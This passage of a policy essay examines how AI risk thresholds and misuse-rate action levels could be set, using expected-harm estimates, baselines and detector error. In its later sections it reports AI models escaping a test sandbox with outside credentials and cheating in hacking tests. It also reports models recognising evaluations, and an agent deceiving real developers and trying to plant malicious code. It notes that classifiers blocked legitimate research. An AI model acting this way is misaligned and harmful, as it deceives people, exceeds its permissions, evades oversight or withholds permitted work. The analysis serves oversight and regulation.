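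However, the code lets each company choose its own tiers and format for estimating risk, so the AI Office can't average one company's "moderate" with another's 2%. California had a similar problem with its early industrial data. The AI Office could avoid it by asking every signatory to run the same few tests in addition to its own, even if no threshold yet depends on the results.

### Two American designs

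The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, leaves more to the user than the EU code does. It is a voluntary guide to identifying, measuring and managing AI risks, and each organization decides how much risk to tolerate. This flexibility makes sense because the guide has to suit a hospital's scheduling software as well as a frontier model. But an organization can follow it without setting a threshold in advance or showing one to a regulator, so it is less likely than the EU code to produce numbers that anyone can compare.

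President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the government choose the threshold for hacking risk, whereas the EU code leaves that choice to the company. The order gave officials from the Treasury and the departments of War and Homeland Security 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of AI models. This process is also meant to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order itself contains no threshold and assigns the determination to the director of the National Security Agency (Federal Register, 2026).

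Secrecy prevents developers from training models on the tests and attackers from learning which abilities worry the government most. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". But outsiders cannot check whether the threshold is sensible or whether officials have changed it, and a developer may not know whether its next model will cross it.

These drawbacks matter less because developers can decline to take part. The order rules out using the system to create mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access.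 A threshold set too low might delay a cooperative developer by about a month, while one set too high could keep the government from examining a dangerous model before release.

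## Thresholds stated as harm: casualty figures and modelled expected harm

A legislature can also set a threshold in deaths or dollars, without deciding which abilities make a model dangerous. California's SB 53, which also sets a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) attributes the same figures to New York's RAISE Act. xAI's safety framework sets its threshold for catastrophic misuse at 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*.

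Legislators could set these thresholds without a baseline because they were judging how much harm is too much in one event. Fifty deaths are equally bad whether such incidents happen every year or have never happened. By contrast, a limit on the misuse rate may be strict or lenient depending on the normal rate.

The figures are harder to apply because an unreleased model has not hurt anyone yet. Somebody has to estimate how likely it is to contribute to such an incident, and SB 53 gives no number for that likelihood. Suppose one evaluator puts the yearly chance of a 50-death incident at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 100,000. They agree on what counts as a catastrophe but may still disagree about whether the developer needs to act. In California the disagreement has limited consequences, because the state can fine a company for breaking its own safety framework but not for exceeding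 a common limit on risk.

### Blocking a model in court

The consequences would be more serious under a federal bill that Anthropic drafted, which reuses SB 53's figures as part of the condition for blocking a model. The government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, 2026, after Anthropic had been circulating it in Congress. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that its wording on this point was "not precise enough" and said it would revise it.

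The case for a demanding standard is reasonable, because blocking a model could cost its developer billions of dollars and a court hearing protects the company from an official who acts on a guess. But the standard would be very hard to meet for some of the worst risks. Developing a biological weapon may take several years, so the government might not be able to show that an attack was imminent until long after the model's release.

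The burden of proof matters as much as the casualty figure. Anthropic added safeguards in May 2025 because it was uncertain whether a model was dangerous. Under the draft bill, the government would have to prove the danger, so a model with the same uncertainty would stay on the market.

### How to calculate expected harm

Researchers have tried to supply the missing probabilities by calculating expected harm, which is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and the damage from each success. As an invented example, suppose that criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The expected harm is 1,000 × 0.02 × $2 million, or $40 million a year. If a new AI model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $90 million a year. That increase of $50 million would be well below a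 regulatory threshold of $100 million in added annual harm.

In practice nobody would know the success rate so exactly. If the true rate with AI could be anywhere from 2% to 6%, AI could have added anywhere from $20 million to $140 million, and the threshold falls inside that range. The baseline may be wrong too. If the 3% is correct but only 1% of attacks succeeded before AI, the original harm was $20 million and AI has added $70 million.

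The calculation still helps because it narrows the question to whether more than about 4.7% of attacks succeed, the rate at which the addition reaches $100 million. If the regulator could count every attempt for a year and found 45 successes in 1,500, it could be fairly confident that the true rate was between about 2% and 4%, assuming the attacks were independent. But that count would have to include failed attacks, which victims often don't notice or report.

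### Why an estimate should inform the decision but not make it

Koessler and colleagues would use such calculations to choose capability thresholds. In the example, the regulator would look for the level of hacking ability at which 4.7% of attacks succeed, then require stronger safeguards for models that reach it. The regulator would also weigh other evidence, including expert judgment, before setting the threshold.

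They argue for starting from risk mainly because harm is what society cares about, whereas a capability threshold may single out an ability that turns out to be harmless. Harm also provides a common unit. If a company accepts the same number of expected deaths from cyberattacks as from pathogens, it is less likely to spend most of its safety budget on the smaller danger. A regulator that limits risk also doesn't have to prescribe safeguards that may soon be obsolete, and companies can look for cheaper or better ones.

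Koessler and colleagues still argue against relying on the estimates mainly because the estimates are poor, partly because companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who wants to attack and where society is vulnerable. To make it harder for a company to produce a conveniently low estimate, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about each stage of a biological attack, so that no assessor estimates the overall risk.

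Setting a threshold also requires deciding how much risk is acceptable, and other industries have reached very different answers even with much better data. In one survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Part of that gap may come from differences in what each rule covers. For example, US regulators of rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. The number more than tripled, but the overall standard hardly changed. The time period also matters, because a limit on harm within 12 months of release would miss a weapons project that takes three years.

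For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues suggest that exceeding a risk threshold could oblige a company to notify its board or the regulator, or to run more tests, which would make the threshold an action level. They would also let a company keep a capability threshold that looks too lenient if the model's benefits are large or there are good reasons to distrust the risk estimate. This flexibility makes sense while estimates are poor, but it also lets a company dismiss an estimate it doesn't like.

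### A baseline for cyberattacks without AI

To estimate how much harm AI adds, researchers first need to estimate the harm without it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind, they estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. To get the chance of success, they broke each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of hackers' methods, and multiplied the chances of completing each step.

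The baseline figures came from police and government agencies, security companies, consultancies and the specialist press. Most covered the previous two or three years. Murray and colleagues treated this as a period before AI gave attackers much help, noting that in May 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o could solve only 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Each baseline was reviewed by one cybersecurity expert, whose corrections the team usually accepted.

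This is more than anyone has for the misuse rate of AI models, but the data are weak. Attackers publish little, and mostly about their successes. Victims may hide an attack to protect their reputation, or never discover it. Sources give widely different values for the same statistic. Criminal methods also change quickly. One ransomware group that used to encrypt and steal its victims' data increasingly just steals it.

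The baseline will also be hard to improve. Criminals now commonly use AI, so researchers can't collect new data on attacks in a world without it and can only reinterpret old records. A regulator that expects to need a baseline should therefore start collecting data before the technology spreads.

To estimate the effect of AI, the team asked experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular hacking exercises. It approached 43 experts, and the nine who agreed gave estimates, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. This took so much work that the nine covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight scenarios, the team used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it prompted to answer as five different experts.

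Murray and colleagues compared experts' estimates with an AI's for the ransomware scenario. The AI's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because the risk model multiplies these quantities together, halving three of them cuts the expected harm to an eighth. In some cases, the experts' estimate of the total increase in harm was more than ten times the AI's.

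In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 increased expected harm. In the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, it seemed to reduce harm. Murray and colleagues suspect this is partly because the AI estimators predicted that current tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly because they gave ranges that were too narrow. A narrow range can lower the estimated average by leaving out rare, extreme losses. If 99 attacks cost $1 million each and one costs $901 million, the average is $10 million, but an estimator who ignores the extreme case will put it at $1 million.

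The models also leave out improvements in defenses, which probably makes the estimates too high, and assume that attackers can get around an AI company's safeguards. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now. They consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as which steps of an attack AI helps with most.

### A common threshold for hacking

Anterola and colleagues wanted minimum thresholds that every company would share and outsiders could check. For hacking, they started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divided that total among ten kinds of attack, choosing values that would add up to it. For ransomware and similar attacks on large companies, for example, they assumed 50,000 attempts a year, half of them successful and costing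 $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion.

They then estimated how much harm a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it. For these attacks on large companies, they assumed 10% more attempts, or 5,000, with 60% of the additional attempts succeeding. At $4 million per successful attack, the added harm would be $12 billion. Across all ten kinds of attack, the estimate was $67.9 billion a year.

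The $12 billion counts only the additional attempts. If the existing attackers also used the model and succeeded 60% of the time instead of 50%, they would add another $20 billion. Assuming that existing attackers also benefit from AI therefore nearly triples the estimate.

The 60% is uncertain too. It comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten runs. Anterola and colleagues also estimated the success rate by multiplying the chances of success at each step, which gave 8.4%. They present the sevenfold gap as an open question.

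They compare their total with SB 53's $1 billion threshold, but only as a rough reference, because the threshold applies to damage from a single incident and their total covers a year. If criminals hijacked 100,000 accounts and stole $10,000 from each, the losses would reach $1 billion without any incident that qualifies as catastrophic under SB 53. About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, simple malware and other attacks that need little skill.

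Even so, the estimated harm from public access to such a model stays above $1 billion a year under large changes in the assumptions. It would exceed that amount even if cybercrime cost only $100 billion to begin with, or if defenders' use of AI offset three-quarters of the low-skill attacks. But this result is of little help in choosing a capability threshold, because by the same method a model that never finished the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion, nearly fifty times the $1 billion reference.

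Anterola and colleagues propose requiring a company to strengthen its safeguards once its model completes the whole simulated attack in at least one run of up to 100 million tokens. This threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figures. They chose it because no model had reached it before 2026 and any higher success rate, such as 5%, would be harder to justify. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in six. Only OpenAI had a formal threshold for hacking at the time, but this rule would have required both models' developers to strengthen their safeguards.

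To avoid relying on one lucky run, the rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. This adds no protection, because with the chosen type of interval, a single success in any number of runs puts the lower end above zero. The rule is also likely to miss a model that can succeed but rarely does. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten runs, but only an 8% chance of failing all of 50. The threshold's strictness therefore depends on the number of runs, which a regulator would need to fix in advance.

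The dollar figures are more useful for judging safeguards. To bring the added harm below $1 billion, a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what it would be if the model were open to everyone. Anterola and colleagues estimate that restricting the model to vetted customers would reduce the harm to about $0.3 billion a year. But that estimate rests on their own guesses about how well vetting works, so they treat the 1.5% as a target for auditors to check.

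### Why biology has no number yet

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons but could not produce a threshold. The two risks differ in what people can observe about them.

| What the calculation needs | Cyberattacks | Biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Crime reports and surveys give partial counts | Sophisticated modern attacks are close to nonexistent |
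| Chance of success | Testers can run a full attack on a simulated network | Nobody has observed a full modern attack, and tests cover only some stages |
| Harm per success | Breach reports and insurance claims give rough costs | Casualty figures are hypothetical |

If researchers misjudge the cost of ransomware, later incidents can correct them. Nobody can correct an estimate of pandemic attacks that way.

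Tests are also most informative about the stages where AI has already changed the most. Models do very well on questions about planning an attack, but there is no accepted test of whether they help someone stabilize or release a pathogen. In Anthropic's trials with experts, written protocols scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just short of the company's warning level of 2. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and had no confidence intervals, so these differences may be noise.

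Anterola and colleagues therefore only describe what a threshold might look like. Such a threshold might apply when AI at least doubles an attacker's overall chance of success at the 90th percentile of a large set of simulations. The help would also have to come at the stages that now stop most attackers, such as acquiring, preparing and releasing the pathogen. The experts' estimates for those stages don't exist yet.

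The condition about stages matters because a ratio can mislead. Suppose an attacker has a 40% chance of planning an attack correctly, a 1% chance of producing the pathogen and a 10% chance of releasing it effectively. The overall chance of success is 0.04%. If AI raises the chance of correct planning to 80%, the overall chance doubles, but only to 0.08%. Koessler and colleagues recommend measuring increases in absolute terms for a similar reason: a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. A small absolute increase still matters if the harm is large enough. If a successful attack would kill a million people, the additional 0.04 percentage points amount to 400 expected deaths per attempt.

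The proposed threshold is also limited to attacks on the scale of a pandemic, whereas SB 53 covers any incident that kills more than 50 people. A model could make smaller attacks much easier without reaching the threshold.

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold of five times the normal rate of progress, sustained for at least three months, and don't estimate harm. A baseline exists for this rate because developers have published test scores for years. Anthropic's capability index rose from 145 to 161 in the 134 days between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, 2.7 times the earlier rate. The threshold is achievable partly because it follows OpenAI's existing policy, which Anterola and colleagues consider the least demanding of the three company policies they compare.

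### "Good, not perfect" and the charge of false precision

A skeptic could fairly object that a figure like $67.9 billion is too precise, because its baseline is uncertain by a factor of ten and several other inputs are guesses. Once such a number appears in a law or a company policy, people may forget how little evidence supports it.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, by researchers at UC Berkeley, concedes that estimates for rare catastrophes may yield only a very broad range of plausible values instead of a clear line. It still calls for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety, so that policies are in place before such harm occurs.

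They would do this partly by leaving a margin. For a model whose weights (its trained parameters) the developer plans to publish, they suggest setting the threshold perhaps halfway to the ability of a human expert, because the developer can't withdraw the model later. They also think some thresholds should ignore a model's safeguards, since users can often get around them or remove them by retraining the model. That advice conflicts with any calculation that makes a dangerous model acceptable by assuming customer vetting works.

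The Berkeley researchers let developers compare the threshold with either the average estimate or the upper end of the range. In the invented example, the model passes if the regulator uses the central estimate of $50 million and fails if it uses the upper end of $140 million. When a range includes the threshold, the researchers recommend testing a larger sample to narrow the range. They also warn against treating every detectable increase as intolerable, because companies would then have a reason not to look for increases. Wagner found the same incentive among firms that avoided sampling their stormwater.

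The follow-up, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, proposes reporting a probability for each possible outcome instead of a single figure. This shows the uncertainty but doesn't ensure the probabilities are right. In the cyberattack study, the AI estimators gave narrower ranges than the human experts, with no sign that this was justified. The Berkeley researchers acknowledge that there may be too little data to support a detailed model, and that no model can determine how much risk is intolerable.

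With explicit numbers, readers can at least see the guesswork that wording such as "significantly help" hides. Anyone who doubts the $12 billion figure for attacks on large companies can point to the choice between success rates of 60% and 8.4%, and propose an experiment to settle which rate to use.

False precision does less damage if the $100 million in the example is an action level, because a guess of 5% instead of 4% leads to more testing rather than a penalty. The tests might also replace the guess with a measurement. For biological weapons, better measurements may not arrive in time, and the upper end of an honest range could exceed almost any threshold. A rule that uses the upper end would then require safeguards for every capable model until its developer showed that the safeguards were unnecessary, much as Anthropic's policy did in 2025.

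## A misuse-rate action level, worked through with numbers

A misuse rate is easier to obtain than an estimate of expected harm because an AI company can count misuse in its own records. A regulator could ask for the rate now and set an action level, a monthly rate above which the company would have to find out the cause. It is hard to choose a level that separates an unusually bad month from an ordinary one.

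### Rates that companies have published

Some published rates resemble a misuse rate but measure something else. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated what share of ChatGPT users and messages show signs of a mental-health emergency. Cyber Daily quotes its figures on suicide, and the ethicist Irina Raicu quotes those on psychosis and mania in *About chatbot psychosis*.

| Sign of an emergency | Users active in a given week | Messages |
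|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (1,500 per million) | 0.05% (500 per million) |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% (700 per million) | 0.01% (100 per million) |

About twice as many users showed suicidal signs as showed signs of psychosis or mania, but among messages the ratio was five to one. The user figure for suicide covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. If a rule capped "the rate of harmful use" without specifying whether to count users or messages, each company could report whichever figure looked better.

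OpenAI warned in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that small differences in measurement can greatly change the reported numbers for events this rare. It expected its estimates to change as it refined its categories and methods, even if people's behavior stayed the same. The estimates also measure rates of distress, so they can't serve as a baseline for people who use a model to harm others.

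Anthropic has reported that it found one kind of unwanted action by its models in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, or under 100 per million. An upper bound like this is not much use as a baseline, because the true rate could rise from 10 to 90 per million without exceeding it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave fuller figures on models that cheat in hacking tests. It ran five models 475 times each and found cheating rates from 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) to 14.1% (GPT-5.4), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI used an AI monitor to count the cheating and called the results lower bounds because the monitor may have missed cases. Because the number of runs is known, readers can calculate that chance alone leaves GPT-5.4's rate uncertain by about 3 percentage points either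 way. A misuse rate should also come with its sample size, its counting method and any likely undercount.

Even a well-documented count can produce very different rates depending on how it is grouped, and an average across models or companies can hide the one that needs attention. In July 2026, AI agents in another round of AISI's hacking tests took actions that affected real people outside the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* gives the total for all seven models as 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. The other six models therefore did so in only 1 of their 79 runs, or about 1%.

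### Twelve months of readings

Suppose a company confirms these monthly numbers of misuses per million conversations over a year: 12, 9, 15, 11, 30, 10, 13, 8, 14, 12, 10 and 12. The mean is 13 and the standard deviation is 5.7. The table applies the three methods that Currier and colleagues proposed for stormwater, with an invented consensus value.

| Method | All twelve months | Without the month at 30 |
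|---|---|---|
| Mean plus two standard deviations | 24.4 | 15.7 |
| 90th percentile | 14.9 | 14.0 |
| Consensus on what is plainly unacceptable | 100 | 100 |

Leaving out one month lowers the first result by almost 9 points, from 24.4 to 15.7. At 24.4, misuse could rise more than 80% above its average before the company had to act. At 15.7, the company would have to act after a rise of about 40% from the average of the other eleven months.

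The 90th percentile hardly changes when the month at 30 drops out, but it is so close to ordinary readings that the month at 15 exceeds it too. It also depends on how it is calculated. With only twelve readings, it falls between two of them, and statisticians have several conventions for choosing a value there. One common spreadsheet formula gives 14.9 and another gives 25.5. Few legislators would think to specify the formula, but a rule has to name it, at least until there are enough readings for the choice not to matter.

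With a consensus value of 100 per million, misuse could grow to more than seven times its average without exceeding the action level. Experts may struggle to agree on a lower value. In the cyberattack study by Murray and colleagues, experts' estimates of how AI would change quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied much more than their estimates of how it would change probabilities.

Whether the month at 30 belongs in the baseline depends on what caused it. If the company handles 10 million conversations a month, that month had 300 confirmed cases instead of the usual 115 or so. One person with an automated script could have produced all the extra cases, and a count of offending accounts would then barely have risen. If a safeguard had broken down, the regulator could follow EPA's practice and leave the month out. But if a similar wave of attacks comes every year, the baseline should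 include it, and a single year of data can't show whether the attacks recur.

The number of conversations also affects how often a company exceeds the level by chance. A small company with 200,000 conversations a month and a true rate of 13 per million should expect 2.6 cases a month. Five cases would put it at 25 per million, above the level of 24.4, and it would have five or more by chance in about one month out of eight. The company with 10 million conversations would almost never exceed the level by chance.

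### When the detector changes

The rates so far include only the misuse that the company caught. If its detector catches 40% of cases, the 13 it confirms per million conversations represent about 32.5 actual misuses. If the company then installs a detector that catches 80%, the average reported rate doubles to 26, above the action level of 24.4, even though users' behavior hasn't changed. With the new detector, the company would have exceeded the level four times over the same twelve months instead of once.

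This gives the company a reason to keep the worse detector. The opposite error, missing a real increase in misuse, is more dangerous. If misuse doubles while the share of it the detector catches falls from 40% to 20%, the reported rate stays at 13 and nobody investigates.

Anthropic's release of Fable 5.2 in November 2026 shows how much a change of safeguards can affect the number of blocked requests. In early testing, the new model's classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's, including 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If so, many of the earlier blocks presumably stopped legitimate work, and a regulator who measured misuse by blocked requests would have recorded a large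 drop even if misuse had not changed.

A company can correct for this by estimating what share of cases its detector catches. Outside testers could plant 500 misuse conversations among the real ones. If the detector finds 200, it catches 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 44%, and the actual rate is probably between 29 and 36 per million. The planted cases include only methods the testers thought of, so the detector may do worse against real attackers. Reading conversations at random would avoid that problem, but at this rate reviewers would have to read about 31,000 to find one case.

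The detector also flags innocent conversations. If it flags one in 1,000 of them, reviewers receive about 1,000 false alarms per million conversations along with the 13 real cases. If they wrongly confirm 1% of the false alarms, they add 10 cases, and the reported rate rises from 13 to 23 per million. The company therefore has to check its reviewers as well as the detector.

A company may be unable to correct old readings after it switches detectors. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic keeps data from the new models for 30 days for safety monitoring, and that some business customers can choose to have none kept. Under rules like these, a company can't run a new detector on last year's conversations. It has to run the old and new detectors side by side for a month or two before it switches, then use the ratio of their readings to convert the earlier ones.

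### Rare, grave misuse

A rate works best for misuse that happens often. Suppose a company's testers try 3,000 times to get real help from its model with building a biological weapon, and fail every time. If the true success rate were 1 in 1,000, they would still have about a 5% chance of that result, so the test shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, 10,000 real attempts would produce about ten successes.

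To show that the rate is below one in a million, the testers would need about 3 million attempts without a success. If they noticed only 40% of the successes, they would need 7.5 million. Both figures assume that the testers are as inventive as real attackers.

Records of actual use have a different weakness, which is that a single grave case barely changes the overall misuse rate. If a company with 100 million conversations a month has one grave case, its rate rises from 13 per million to 13.01. Tracking grave cases separately makes them visible, but twelve months without one give a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0, so the action level is also 0 and the first case exceeds it. Acting on the first case is sensible, but a regulator could have written that rule without any statistics.

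Attempts are more common than successes, so a company could set an action level for requests that its classifiers block. A sudden rise in requests for help with a particular pathogen is worth investigating even if all of them were blocked. But Fable's classifiers block most biology research tasks, so the count will be mostly legitimate work unless someone reviews the requests. An attacker can also split a project into requests that look harmless individually. Anthropic now monitors usage across multiple requests to find such patterns, many of which a count of individual conversations would miss.

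### How fast a baseline moves

Test results for AI models show how quickly a baseline can become outdated. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a model can reach. The models could not complete most of the tasks without escaping the sandbox. Help Net Security reports the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside it.

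| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

These figures measure the models' own conduct rather than misuse by people, but a regulator setting a threshold for either would have the same problem. Between Mythos 5, released in June 2026, and Mythos 5.2, released in November, the rate fell by a factor of more than 12. An action level set at the mean of the five figures plus two standard deviations would be about 46%, so a model could have a higher rate than any of the five without exceeding it. For conduct that a developer can improve through training, the best rate already achieved is a better reference point than the average. EPA similarly based its limits on well-run plants.

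The next model may not continue the trend. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and attributed much of the difference between models to how developers had trained them. The share of bad behavior that monitors catch can also change. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. An estimate of detector error made in the spring may therefore be too optimistic by the autumn.

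It is also unclear how much of the sandbox improvement would carry over to real use. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behavior in real settings harder to predict. AISI published its own findings in December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

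A model that thinks it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently. Anthropic tried to measure how often it does by having an AI judge score transcripts from 1 to 10 on whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results, in which 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. Cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the 3.1% for test awareness.

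Discarding the suspicious runs would not solve the problem. If 96% of 1,800 runs involved such thoughts, only 72 would remain. Even if the model behaved perfectly in all 72, the true rate of bad behavior could be as high as about 4%. The remaining runs might also be unrepresentative, for example because they were shorter or easier.

A model can make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. In AISI's July incident, a Mythos 5 agent reasoned that the software site GitHub was probably real, but apparently concluded that two developers it found there were part of the test. It sent them deceptive emails and tried to get malicious code into a real project. Tests are useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but the baseline for a misuse rate has to come from actual use.

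### A provisional action level

A regulator could start with a rule like the following, using the invented company's figures:

1. **Definition.** The company counts conversations in which a reviewer confirms a use on a published list of harms, and reports the number of offending accounts alongside. The list has to settle large borderline categories. Anthropic says that copying Claude by training other models on its answers happens at industrial scale, so including it could swamp everything else.
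2. **Detector error.** Every quarter, outside testers plant known cases and check a sample of the reviewers' decisions. The company corrects its count for false confirmations, then divides by the share of planted cases it caught.
3. **Action level.** From the first day, a common ceiling of 100 estimated misuses per million conversations applies to every company. Once a company has a baseline, it also gets a lower level of its own.
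4. **Response.** A company that exceeds its level has ten working days to report whether the cause was a change in detection, in its users or in their behavior, and 30 days to fix any weakness it finds.
5. **Review.** The regulator recalculates the level after six months and whenever the company replaces its main model.
6. **Grave events.** One confirmed case from a separate list, such as real help with a biological weapon, requires an immediate response whatever the overall rate.

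For the company in the example, the regulator could leave out the month with 30 confirmed cases per million and round the result up to 16. The old detector caught 40% of cases, so this level corresponds to an estimated 40 misuses per million. In the baseline year, only the month that was left out would have exceeded it. With the better detector, the level corresponds to 32 confirmed cases per million, and the same month, now at 60, is still the only one above it. The company can therefore improve its detector without triggering an investigation.

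The lower level makes sense here because a false alarm leads only to an inquiry. A small company should combine several months of conversations before comparing its misuse rate with the level, since a few chance cases could otherwise push the rate over it.

The common ceiling is only a guess, and it is lenient for this company, whose estimated average is 32.5. It is meant to catch extreme cases before baselines exist and to keep a company with a very high misuse rate from getting an equally high action level. Six months is a short time to collect a baseline, but large companies could report weekly, giving 26 readings instead of six. If the regulator misses the review date, the level should be recalculated automatically from the latest readings, and it should not rise unless someone justifies the increase in writing. Otherwise an outdated level could stay in force for years, as California's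 industrial stormwater permit did.

AISI's response to the July incident is a good example of how to handle a grave event. After an alert about a suspicious connection, AISI stopped the tests and isolated the affected machines within about an hour. It published an incident report on August 4, a week after the tests ended, and searched around 40,000 older transcripts. It then examined why the model had acted as it did and published its findings on October 23 (AISI, 2026). It found no real-world harm, partly because the developer refused the malicious code, but still treated the attempt as serious. A rule for AI companies should also cover failed attempts. It should set separate deadlines for containing an event and for explaining it, because AISI took about an hour to contain this one and almost three months to explain it.
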